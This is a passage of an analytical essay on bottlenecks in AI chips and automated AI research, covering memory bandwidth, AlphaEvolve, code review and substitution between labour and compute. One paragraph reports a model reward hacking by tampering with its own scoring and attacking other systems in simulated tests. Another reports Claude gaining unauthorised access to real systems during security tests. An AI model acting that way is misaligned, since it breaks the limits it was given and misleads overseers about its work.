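Data transfer was still a serious problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a ratio of about 1 to 1 between calculation and communication, so GPUs that did one and then the other would have calculated for only half the time. DeepSeek's engineers devised a schedule called DualPipe, which transfers the data for one batch while the GPU calculates another, and wrote low-level instructions that reserved 20 of each GPU's processing units for communication. They also changed the model so that each token went to experts on at most four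 machines.

This resembles Rosenberg's mechanism, since the engineers knew which part was slow and redesigned the system around it. But the four-machine rule reduces traffic between machines, while the H800's bandwidth had been cut within them. After a token reaches a machine, internal links pass it on to the right experts. These links were about four times as fast as the network on the H800 and would have been about nine times as fast on an unrestricted H100, so a rule that shifts traffic onto them would have been at least as attractive there.

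| DeepSeek's choice | What it saves | Did the H800 have less of it? | Reason to expect it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Links within a machine | Yes | Weak |
| Four-machine rule | Links between machines | No | The network is slower than the internal links on either chip |
| Overlapping transfer and calculation | Time spent on communication | Partly | Others had already worked on pipeline schedules |
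| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | No | NVIDIA's software already supported it |
| Compressed cache | Memory | No | Earlier methods had also made the cache smaller |

DeepSeek had also economised on links before. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an earlier cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs, which its owners started building in 2021, before the export rules. They chose ordinary PCIe connections over NVIDIA's fastest ones, which roughly halved construction costs, and wrote software to compensate. They report 80 per cent of the performance of NVIDIA's own system. A team that did this to save money would probably have worked on communication even without the rules.

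The export rules also limited how many chips DeepSeek could get. Zhao and colleagues say their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. When chips are scarce, methods that get more out of each one, such as the compressed cache and 8-bit training, become more valuable. This pressure looks more like an ordinary price effect, and companies elsewhere that paid heavily for chips had much the same reason to economise. The rules therefore explain well why DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism and fairly well why it did the low-level communication work, but they probably only strengthened its reasons for the rest. Comparing DeepSeek with a similar team that had unrestricted access to chips would give a clearer answer, but the leading American companies publish much less about how they train their models.

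Huawei's response is closer to the French search for synthetic soda because Huawei built a substitute, the CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 of its own AI chips with fast links. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) used DeepSeek's methods for running its models on NVIDIA chips as a reference for running them on the CloudMatrix384.

### Why the gap widened despite the effort

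Engineers worked on memory and links, but designers of AI chips put much of their effort into arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues complain that these designers favoured peak computing speed over the performance of programs limited by memory, sometimes removing caches to fit more arithmetic units. Ma and Patterson similarly complain that many academic researchers still study computing for data centres. Both papers argue for more work on memory, so they may overstate the neglect, but the specifications of new chips support their complaints.

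The Rubin generation shows the same order of improvement as the 20-year record. At its announcement, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin Most Advanced AI Platform* put 4-bit arithmetic for training at 3.5 times that of the previous generation, Blackwell, and Wccftech gave 2.8 times for memory bandwidth and 2 times for links. NVIDIA now lists lower speeds for the last two, which bring the increases down to about 2.4 and 1.7. All three improved, but arithmetic improved most. (The figure is for 4-bit numbers, and the comparison could differ for other formats.)

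Cost explains part of this. A designer can add arithmetic units by using smaller transistors or simpler number formats, but adding bandwidth requires more wires, taller stacks and better packaging. DRAM is also improving more slowly. The capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase will take more than ten. For some firms, these costs may outweigh the greater value of better memory.

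Arithmetic capacity also remained valuable for much of the work, because GPUs had to train models as well as run them. Training can use the extra capacity that sits idle during text generation. Ma and Patterson note that no GPU or comparable Google chip had been designed solely for running language models.

Model designers also added to the demand for memory. Mixture-of-experts models use less arithmetic for their size, which encouraged designers to make them larger, and larger models need more memory and more links between chips. Gholami and colleagues noticed that researchers had designed bigger models each time GPUs gained memory. Extra memory lets researchers do more, but they soon use it up.

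A widening gap in the hardware also overstates the harm, because the growth rates compare only what chips can do, and programs changed too. If a model needs to move a tenth as much data for the same result, its users benefit as they would from ten times the bandwidth, even though the chip is the same. Engineers put part of their effort to overcome the memory wall into software, which neither the bandwidth figures nor a count of memory inventions would include.

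## Would automated AI research aim at its own scarcest input?

Designers of AI chips kept adding arithmetic units while memory fell further behind, partly because arithmetic was cheaper to improve. AI systems now help improve chips, software and other AI systems, and they might respond differently to such imbalances. Automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out most of the research on AI, does not fully exist yet, because people still choose most of the goals. But AI companies' reports about their tools show where some of the effort has gone.

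### Which input lags?

AI research uses ideas, code, data, people who check the results, and research compute, which is the computing capacity available for experiments rather than for serving customers. Compute depends on chips and electricity. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, code had become plentiful by mid-2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Employees also had far more new ideas than the company could pursue.

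Anthropic named human code review as a new bottleneck, and it still relied on people to decide which problems were worth working on. To test Claude's judgement, it took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In another set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

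Checking also limited the supply of training data. Companies train models partly on reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them, because a person had to decide what to do about each one its software flagged.

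How far compute lags is harder to judge. By 2026, running an experiment at Anthropic took almost no human time but still used compute, and the company expects compute to limit the pace of research if AI systems ever do all of it. It names chip factories, electricity grids and interconnect as possible limits but measures none of them. The answer also depends on the time span. Over a week, a laboratory has to manage with the chips and reviewers it has, but over several years it can order more chips and hire more reviewers, so factories and power stations become likelier limits. To rank the inputs, a laboratory would have to estimate how much 10 per cent more of each one alone would speed up its research, and Anthropic gives no such estimates.

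### Reasons to expect a strong pull

Rosenberg's farmers lacked the training to solve the problems they saw. This is less of a difficulty for a laboratory with AI workers, which can switch a model from writing new features to speeding up chip code on the same day. It can also measure how long its chips sit idle and which parts of a program take the most time. Because compute is expensive, its price and the visible waste often point to the same problem.

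The business professor Ethan Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, applied Hughes's term "reverse salient" to the uneven abilities of AI models. He argued that companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back, citing how rapidly models improved at mathematics once it had become an obvious barrier. He also noted that language models could already summarise a document well but had to build slides by writing code, and that the results were dull until Google released a much better image generator in late 2025.

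Mollick identified the image bottleneck after Google had relieved it, so this example could be called circular. But he also suggested memory, real-time learning and physical action as possible next bottlenecks, and wrote that some laboratory was already treating each as a reverse salient. Because that claim has a date, a historian could check it. It concerns the abilities companies want their models to have, though, which are not necessarily the inputs that limit research.

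### AI systems that save compute

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works more directly on the inputs to AI. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that scores each new version. Language models propose changes to the code, and the correct versions with the best scores become starting points for the next round.

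The table gives Google's own figures for its use of AlphaEvolve. Most come from a Google Cloud page for prospective customers or from Google DeepMind's anniversary review, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and Google had a reason to present the system favourably in both. Gemini is Google's family of language models, and TPUs are its AI chips.

| Task | Gain Google reports | Input saved |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | Compute of all kinds |
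| A matrix-multiplication routine for training Gemini | Routine 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Training compute |
| A routine for running a language model on GPUs | 32% faster | Compute for serving customers |
| Rules for what to keep in a cache | Two days' work instead of months | Engineers' time |
| A circuit in the next generation of TPUs | Unnecessary bits removed | Chip area and power |

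The data-centre case is a technical imbalance in Rosenberg's sense. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, so any free processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for matching jobs to machines that uses memory and processors more evenly. The chip result is weaker evidence of what AI added, because Google's ordinary design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

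The training result suggests that the routine was chosen as much because it was easy to improve as because it held training back. Doing 23 per cent more work per second cut the routine's running time by about 19 per cent. That shortened training by 1 per cent, so the routine must have taken about 5 per cent of training time to begin with, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The work was still worth doing, since a large training run is expensive and AlphaEvolve needed only days for a job that had taken engineers months.

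Anthropic tests this ability by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures too are self-reported, and Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and does not indicate how much faster real training would become. The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task. It shows that Claude became much better at saving compute when told to, but not that it would have chosen this task itself.

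### Effort may follow the score

AlphaEvolve's developers say its main limitation is that it needs problems whose solutions can be evaluated automatically. A computer can time a piece of code in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. It will therefore be easier for AI systems to work on the speed of code than on the choice of projects, regardless of which is scarcer. This resembles Nelson's argument that quick, clear tests make progress easier, but here the tests also help determine where the effort goes.

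An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows the difference between a score and the larger goal. Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to the full-scale models that the research was ultimately meant for.

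A model can also raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where this was possible. In simulated tests, the model would attack other computer systems and tamper with its own scoring to succeed. An automated researcher with this tendency, if given a poor measure of the bottleneck, might raise its score without easing the bottleneck.

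Anthropic answers the wider objection by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. It adds that research judgement may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. The best model's preference rate in the test of poor decisions did rise from 51 to 64 per cent between November 2025 and April 2026. But the judge in that test was another Claude, which could reach a verdict only because the sessions had already ended.

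Companies also direct AI effort elsewhere to earn revenue. Google offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, and Google DeepMind reports that it improved a logistics company's routes by 10.4 per cent and the accuracy of an advertising group's models by 10 per cent. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* applied the system to calculations on encrypted data, so even AI-written code for AI chips need not serve AI research. Commercial work sometimes helps with a shortage in AI. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip manufacturing several times faster.

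Companies can also limit which research their models help with. In the technical report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes limiting how effectively Claude helps with requests to develop frontier language models. The restrictions cover the design of AI chips and the infrastructure for training models on many machines. An outside laboratory could therefore know which input held it back and still not get Claude's full help with it.

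### When review and release become the limit

AI tools have already moved the bottleneck in ordinary software development, where output is easier to count than in research. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request asks colleagues to review and accept changes to a project.

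| Stage | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human work at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The two-part CES formula shows how strong a limit this is. At σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If the AI part and the human part start in balance, a tenfold increase in the AI part raises output by only 26 per cent, and doubling it again adds another 0.03 per cent. Doubling the human part at that point would almost double output. (Their model links several such stages, so these numbers only illustrate the estimate.)

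Some of the decline may reflect how developers package their work, since AI tools may write longer code for the same job and a release may contain more than it used to. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of four large app marketplaces, even though the marketplaces had gained new apps overall. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people needed more time to find them.

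*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that output, measured as pull requests merged per engineer, should double within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and reached the target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

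The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total had tripled, people were still reviewing more than twice as many as before. But most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. In the terms used for other technologies, the company provided some relief by adding reviewers but relied mainly on a bypass. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes showed no sign of a sudden fall in quality, though these measures would miss many slower problems.

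This is good evidence that a lagging part can attract AI effort within months, at least when a company is pursuing a numerical target. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, also suggests that a growing volume of pull requests leads developers to adopt AI for review, although the survey's correlations cannot establish the cause. Of the developers surveyed, 79 per cent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but no more than 23 per cent let it generate review comments on its own.

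Human review may also be declining in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,100 open-source repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that bore no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among contributors with stronger signs of automation ("fleet operators" in the study), the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Open-source projects may not reflect what happens inside the leading companies.

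Anthropic uses Claude to look for faults in every proposed change to its code, so AI effort has gone to the review bottleneck there too. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Because they would have missed the rest, people still have a lot of code to check.

### Accidents and foresight at Anthropic

Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. The move was part of a push that began in early April, before the company disclosed its accidents that summer. Anthropic said it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older security methods could not handle. Researchers also left model training for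 a time to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

This looks more like Whittle's work on the jet engine than Nobel's on dynamite, because Anthropic acted on a limit it expected to reach. But it published its account after the accidents, when it had a reason to emphasise how early it had acted.

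The push in April did not cover the tests that outside organisations ran on Anthropic's models. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after somebody had mistakenly left a testing environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside security tests of unreleased models. It built software that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person, and asked outside testers to check that the environment was sealed before every evaluation.

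These changes fit Rosenberg's idea of accidents as focusing devices much better than the reassignment does, because the accidents turned a general concern with security into work on a specific weakness. Anthropic had searched for such incidents because OpenAI, a rival, disclosed one. Another firm's accident can evidently focus attention too, as the fall of the Tay bridge did for the designers of the Forth bridge.

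Anthropic responded differently when it could not vet its training environments fast enough. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month while staff rebuilt the checking system, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for repair. This restored the balance partly by holding back the part that was ahead. Historians of invention have little reason to record this response, because it need not involve inventing anything.

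Managers made these decisions, and they would have struggled to justify a month's freeze if their only goal had been to train the next model as soon as possible. As MacKenzie argued about missiles, which part lags depends on what somebody wants the system to do. Human review was an obstacle for the software company that wanted to double its merged pull requests, and automatic approval helped to remove it. If a laboratory wants its staff to understand the code its AI systems write, human understanding is the scarce input, and automatic approval can worsen the shortage. AI workers given only the goal of merging more pull requests would have no reason to work on improving that understanding.

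## Would that pull relieve the limit sooner?

Even if a laboratory's AI workers put their effort into whatever limited its research most, they might fail, as the armourers did, or take decades, as the makers of car batteries did. How soon they succeed depends largely on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, because better software can give a laboratory more AI workers within days, while new chips take far longer.

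In the two-part CES formula, L is research labour, from people or AI systems, and C is research compute. L, C and the pace of research all start at 1. The table shows the pace after L, C or both have grown.

| σ | L = 100, C = 1 | L = 1,000,000, C = 1 | Ceiling while C = 1 | L = 100, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 24 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 | 28 |
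| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none | 32 |
| 2 | 30.25 | about 250,000 | none | 43 |

At σ = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour slightly less than doubles the pace of research. At σ = 2, it makes research 30 times as fast. In the last column, the AI workers have also made the laboratory's software ten times as efficient, so each chip does the work of ten, a gain in what researchers call "effective compute". The speed-up at σ = 0.5 then rises from 1.98 to about 18, and σ matters much less, as the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.4 instead of 15. The pace of research therefore depends heavily on how fast software becomes more efficient and whether a laboratory can use the gain to run more experiments.

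### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated σ at 2.58 using raw computing power, which means labour and compute are easy to substitute, and at −0.10 using experiments close to the size of the largest models, which means they are almost impossible to substitute. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but zero is within the estimate's margin of error.

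The same purchases can give both answers. Suppose salaries stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company responds by using eight times as much compute per researcher. Since 8 is 2 cubed, σ is 3. But suppose the largest models have also grown eightfold, and only experiments of about that size are informative. Each experiment now costs four times as much, yet the company runs as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

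The data cannot show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio itself is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

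The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as similar, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. In the equal-weight formula, 0.89 implies a ceiling on acceleration, though a high one of about 300 times the current pace.

### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

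Better software may not relieve the shortage of compute if experiments must keep up with the largest models. Suppose a laboratory's largest training run uses 1,000 units of compute, and an experiment must be at least a hundredth of that size to be informative. With 500 units for experiments, the laboratory can run 50 at 10 units each. If a new method makes all training twice as efficient, experiments as capable as the old ones need only 5 units, so the laboratory could run 100. But it will also use the method to improve its largest model. If experiments have to match that improvement, each still needs 10 units and the laboratory can still run only 50.

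Tom Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks laboratories might learn to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments. He also argues that if the objection were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. In figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, which would cut the number of such experiments by roughly a quarter each year. Davidson's reply is good but not decisive, because the leading companies have also been doubling or tripling their staff every year, and the extra people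 may have made up for the lost experiments.

Other evidence suggests that the benefit of algorithmic improvements depends on scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and check. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training.

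Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean. In it, a model's ability equals its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of its algorithms, A. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. AI workers in this case could produce excellent algorithms that nobody could fully use until more chips were available.

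### The case for rapid relief

Economists' estimates of σ between labour and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would imply that unlimited research labour makes AI progress between 2 and 100 times as fast. Forethought's note argues that these estimates are too low for AI research. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but a forecast has to extrapolate over many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI workers could become faster and cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company whose employees were all as good as its best one would make progress six times as fast as if they were all average.

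Estimates of σ also tend to rise when economists look at longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms take time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI workers might reorganise research in days or weeks, which would quickly bring σ close to 1.

Davidson's main argument against a low σ is that it implies too low a limit on how much AI progress could speed up. At σ = 0.71, trillions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. He finds any limit below tenfold implausible, since such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1, a judgement based partly on talking to AI researchers, and says a sceptic could accept the low limit instead.

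A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that the formula gives absurd results from a different starting date. If an AI company had its present staff but only an abacus, a low σ would imply that modern chips could speed up its research only about fourfold. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. A single σ is unlikely to hold over such a range, which weakens both forecasts of a ceiling and forecasts of unlimited acceleration.

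Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden used a more modest measure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They thought that such an explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and gave about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

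### The case for continued limits

Epoch AI argued the opposite in a post that Forethought quotes. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but pointed out that inputs in most of the economy are hard to substitute. Using the figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing, it concluded that a purely software-driven acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. A model of AI automation by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI uses 0.61 for substitution between tasks. If the same value applied to labour and compute, with equal weights, the ceiling would be about three times the current pace.

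In a remark quoted under LessWrong's copy of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Besiroglu observed that software and hardware have improved at strikingly similar rates, both before and after deep learning and in other kinds of software. He took this as a sign that software progress needs hardware progress. Both might also depend on funding, since a boom in computing pays for more chips and more programmers.

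A lack of high-quality data could also hold back AI systems' abilities, according to an argument by Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own practice data because a computer can check the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage, but in biology, checking an answer often means waiting for a laboratory experiment.

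Davidson borrowed Jones's explanation of long-run substitution, but Jones is cautious about rapid acceleration. In his account of weak links, growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Productivity at the tasks people keep still grows slowly.

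The effect also depends on each input's share. The first table gives labour and compute equal weight, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has a weight of a third and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour raises the pace of research by only 50%.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti's paper puts output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Those figures are for a whole economy, including nursing, building and farming. An AI laboratory does most of its work on computers and can often measure the result, so its weak links could be removed much sooner. But the argument still applies to whatever the laboratory cannot automate.

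### How fast does software improve?

The first calculation assumed a tenfold gain in efficiency. The table gives estimates of how fast AI software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these estimates from several research groups. The last column shows how long a tenfold gain would take at each rate.

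| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model improvements that help at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | 26 years |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed score | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Training a model to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Initial training of language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 2.3 years |
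| Running a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 2 years |
| The whole process of making a model, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| The whole process of making a model, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 1 year |

The last estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but each is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the initial training of language models runs from 1.8 to about 6 times a year. All the estimates mostly describe research that people did with little help from AI.

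AI workers would also have to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists measure this with a ratio, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of research yields more than enough capacity for the next, and slows if r is below 1. The central estimates Tadepalli collected are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and most of the ranges include 1.

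Tadepalli's own estimate for the efficiency of running AI models is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling research effort makes AI workers 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

### Efficiency and ability have to improve together

Most earlier models of this loop treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute.

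To sustain an acceleration, AI workers must both become more efficient at their current tasks and learn new ones. If they only become more efficient, the remaining human tasks soon limit the pace. If they only learn new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work. The loop therefore has its own lagging part, which was efficiency in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Both conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration held in 49 per cent of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the inputs only span the published evidence.

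His result is probably too favourable in one respect, because the model includes the compute that laboratories use to run AI workers but not the compute for experiments, which is the input that most worries the sceptics. It is probably too unfavourable in another, because the model treats an AI system with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient one.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a promising start could stall. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Cutting that step's compute to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and cutting it to zero would reduce the total only to 50. They expect such "growth spurts" where results are easy to check, as with the chip routines that AlphaEvolve sped up. Progress then slows until AI systems learn to improve the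 other step.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Software can respond faster than hardware. Chan and colleagues note that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Training a new model falls in between, since a large run can take three months or more. Improving an existing model avoids some of that wait, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

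AI systems can reduce the time it takes to design a chip, but the chip still has to be manufactured. The circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified had to wait for the next generation of Google's chips. High-bandwidth memory also has to be manufactured, and at its past rate of improvement, bandwidth per stack takes nearly eleven years to increase tenfold. Most estimates of software efficiency imply a tenfold gain in about two years.

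The total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, or tenfold in just under two years, which is about as fast as software improves. But that growth comes from orders and factories that companies paid for earlier, so it can't speed up much within a few months when a laboratory's AI workers need to run more experiments. Higher revenue can pay for more chips later, and Cunningham and colleagues include this in their wider model as a slower loop.

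Supplying electricity and constructing buildings also require other people's consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Like the dispute over Yucca Mountain, this tension may persist even with better engineering.

AI workers are therefore more likely to bypass hardware limits than to relieve them. DeepSeek's compressed cache bypassed a memory limit, and a tenfold gain in software efficiency would bypass a compute limit. Such workarounds would help only with the part of the problem that software can address.

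### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would now keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year
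- the increase in research productivity from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured directly
- the response of the index to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, which requires one more point on the index to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, since it is the staff's own estimate and labour is only one input to research. Technical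 workers surveyed by the evaluation organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2 to 4 per cent a point.

The conclusion depends on how fast software improves. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and there is some sign of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

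Cunningham and colleagues think the return to better AI has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate its current value. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, also judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. This is strong evidence that AI does more of the work, but weaker evidence that progress is faster, because a laboratory that automates a quarter of its tasks can still be held up by the rest.

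### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions on both sides are shakier than most people realise. AI companies hold much of what is missing. The most useful measurements would be:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is improving at the largest scale
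- each company's spending on researchers, experiments and the running of AI workers, recorded every year
- the benefit of the same improvements at several sizes of model, to show how well small experiments predict large ones
- the progress of research teams that receive randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and compute.

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration in his model. Knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. That ranking might change if his model included compute for experiments.

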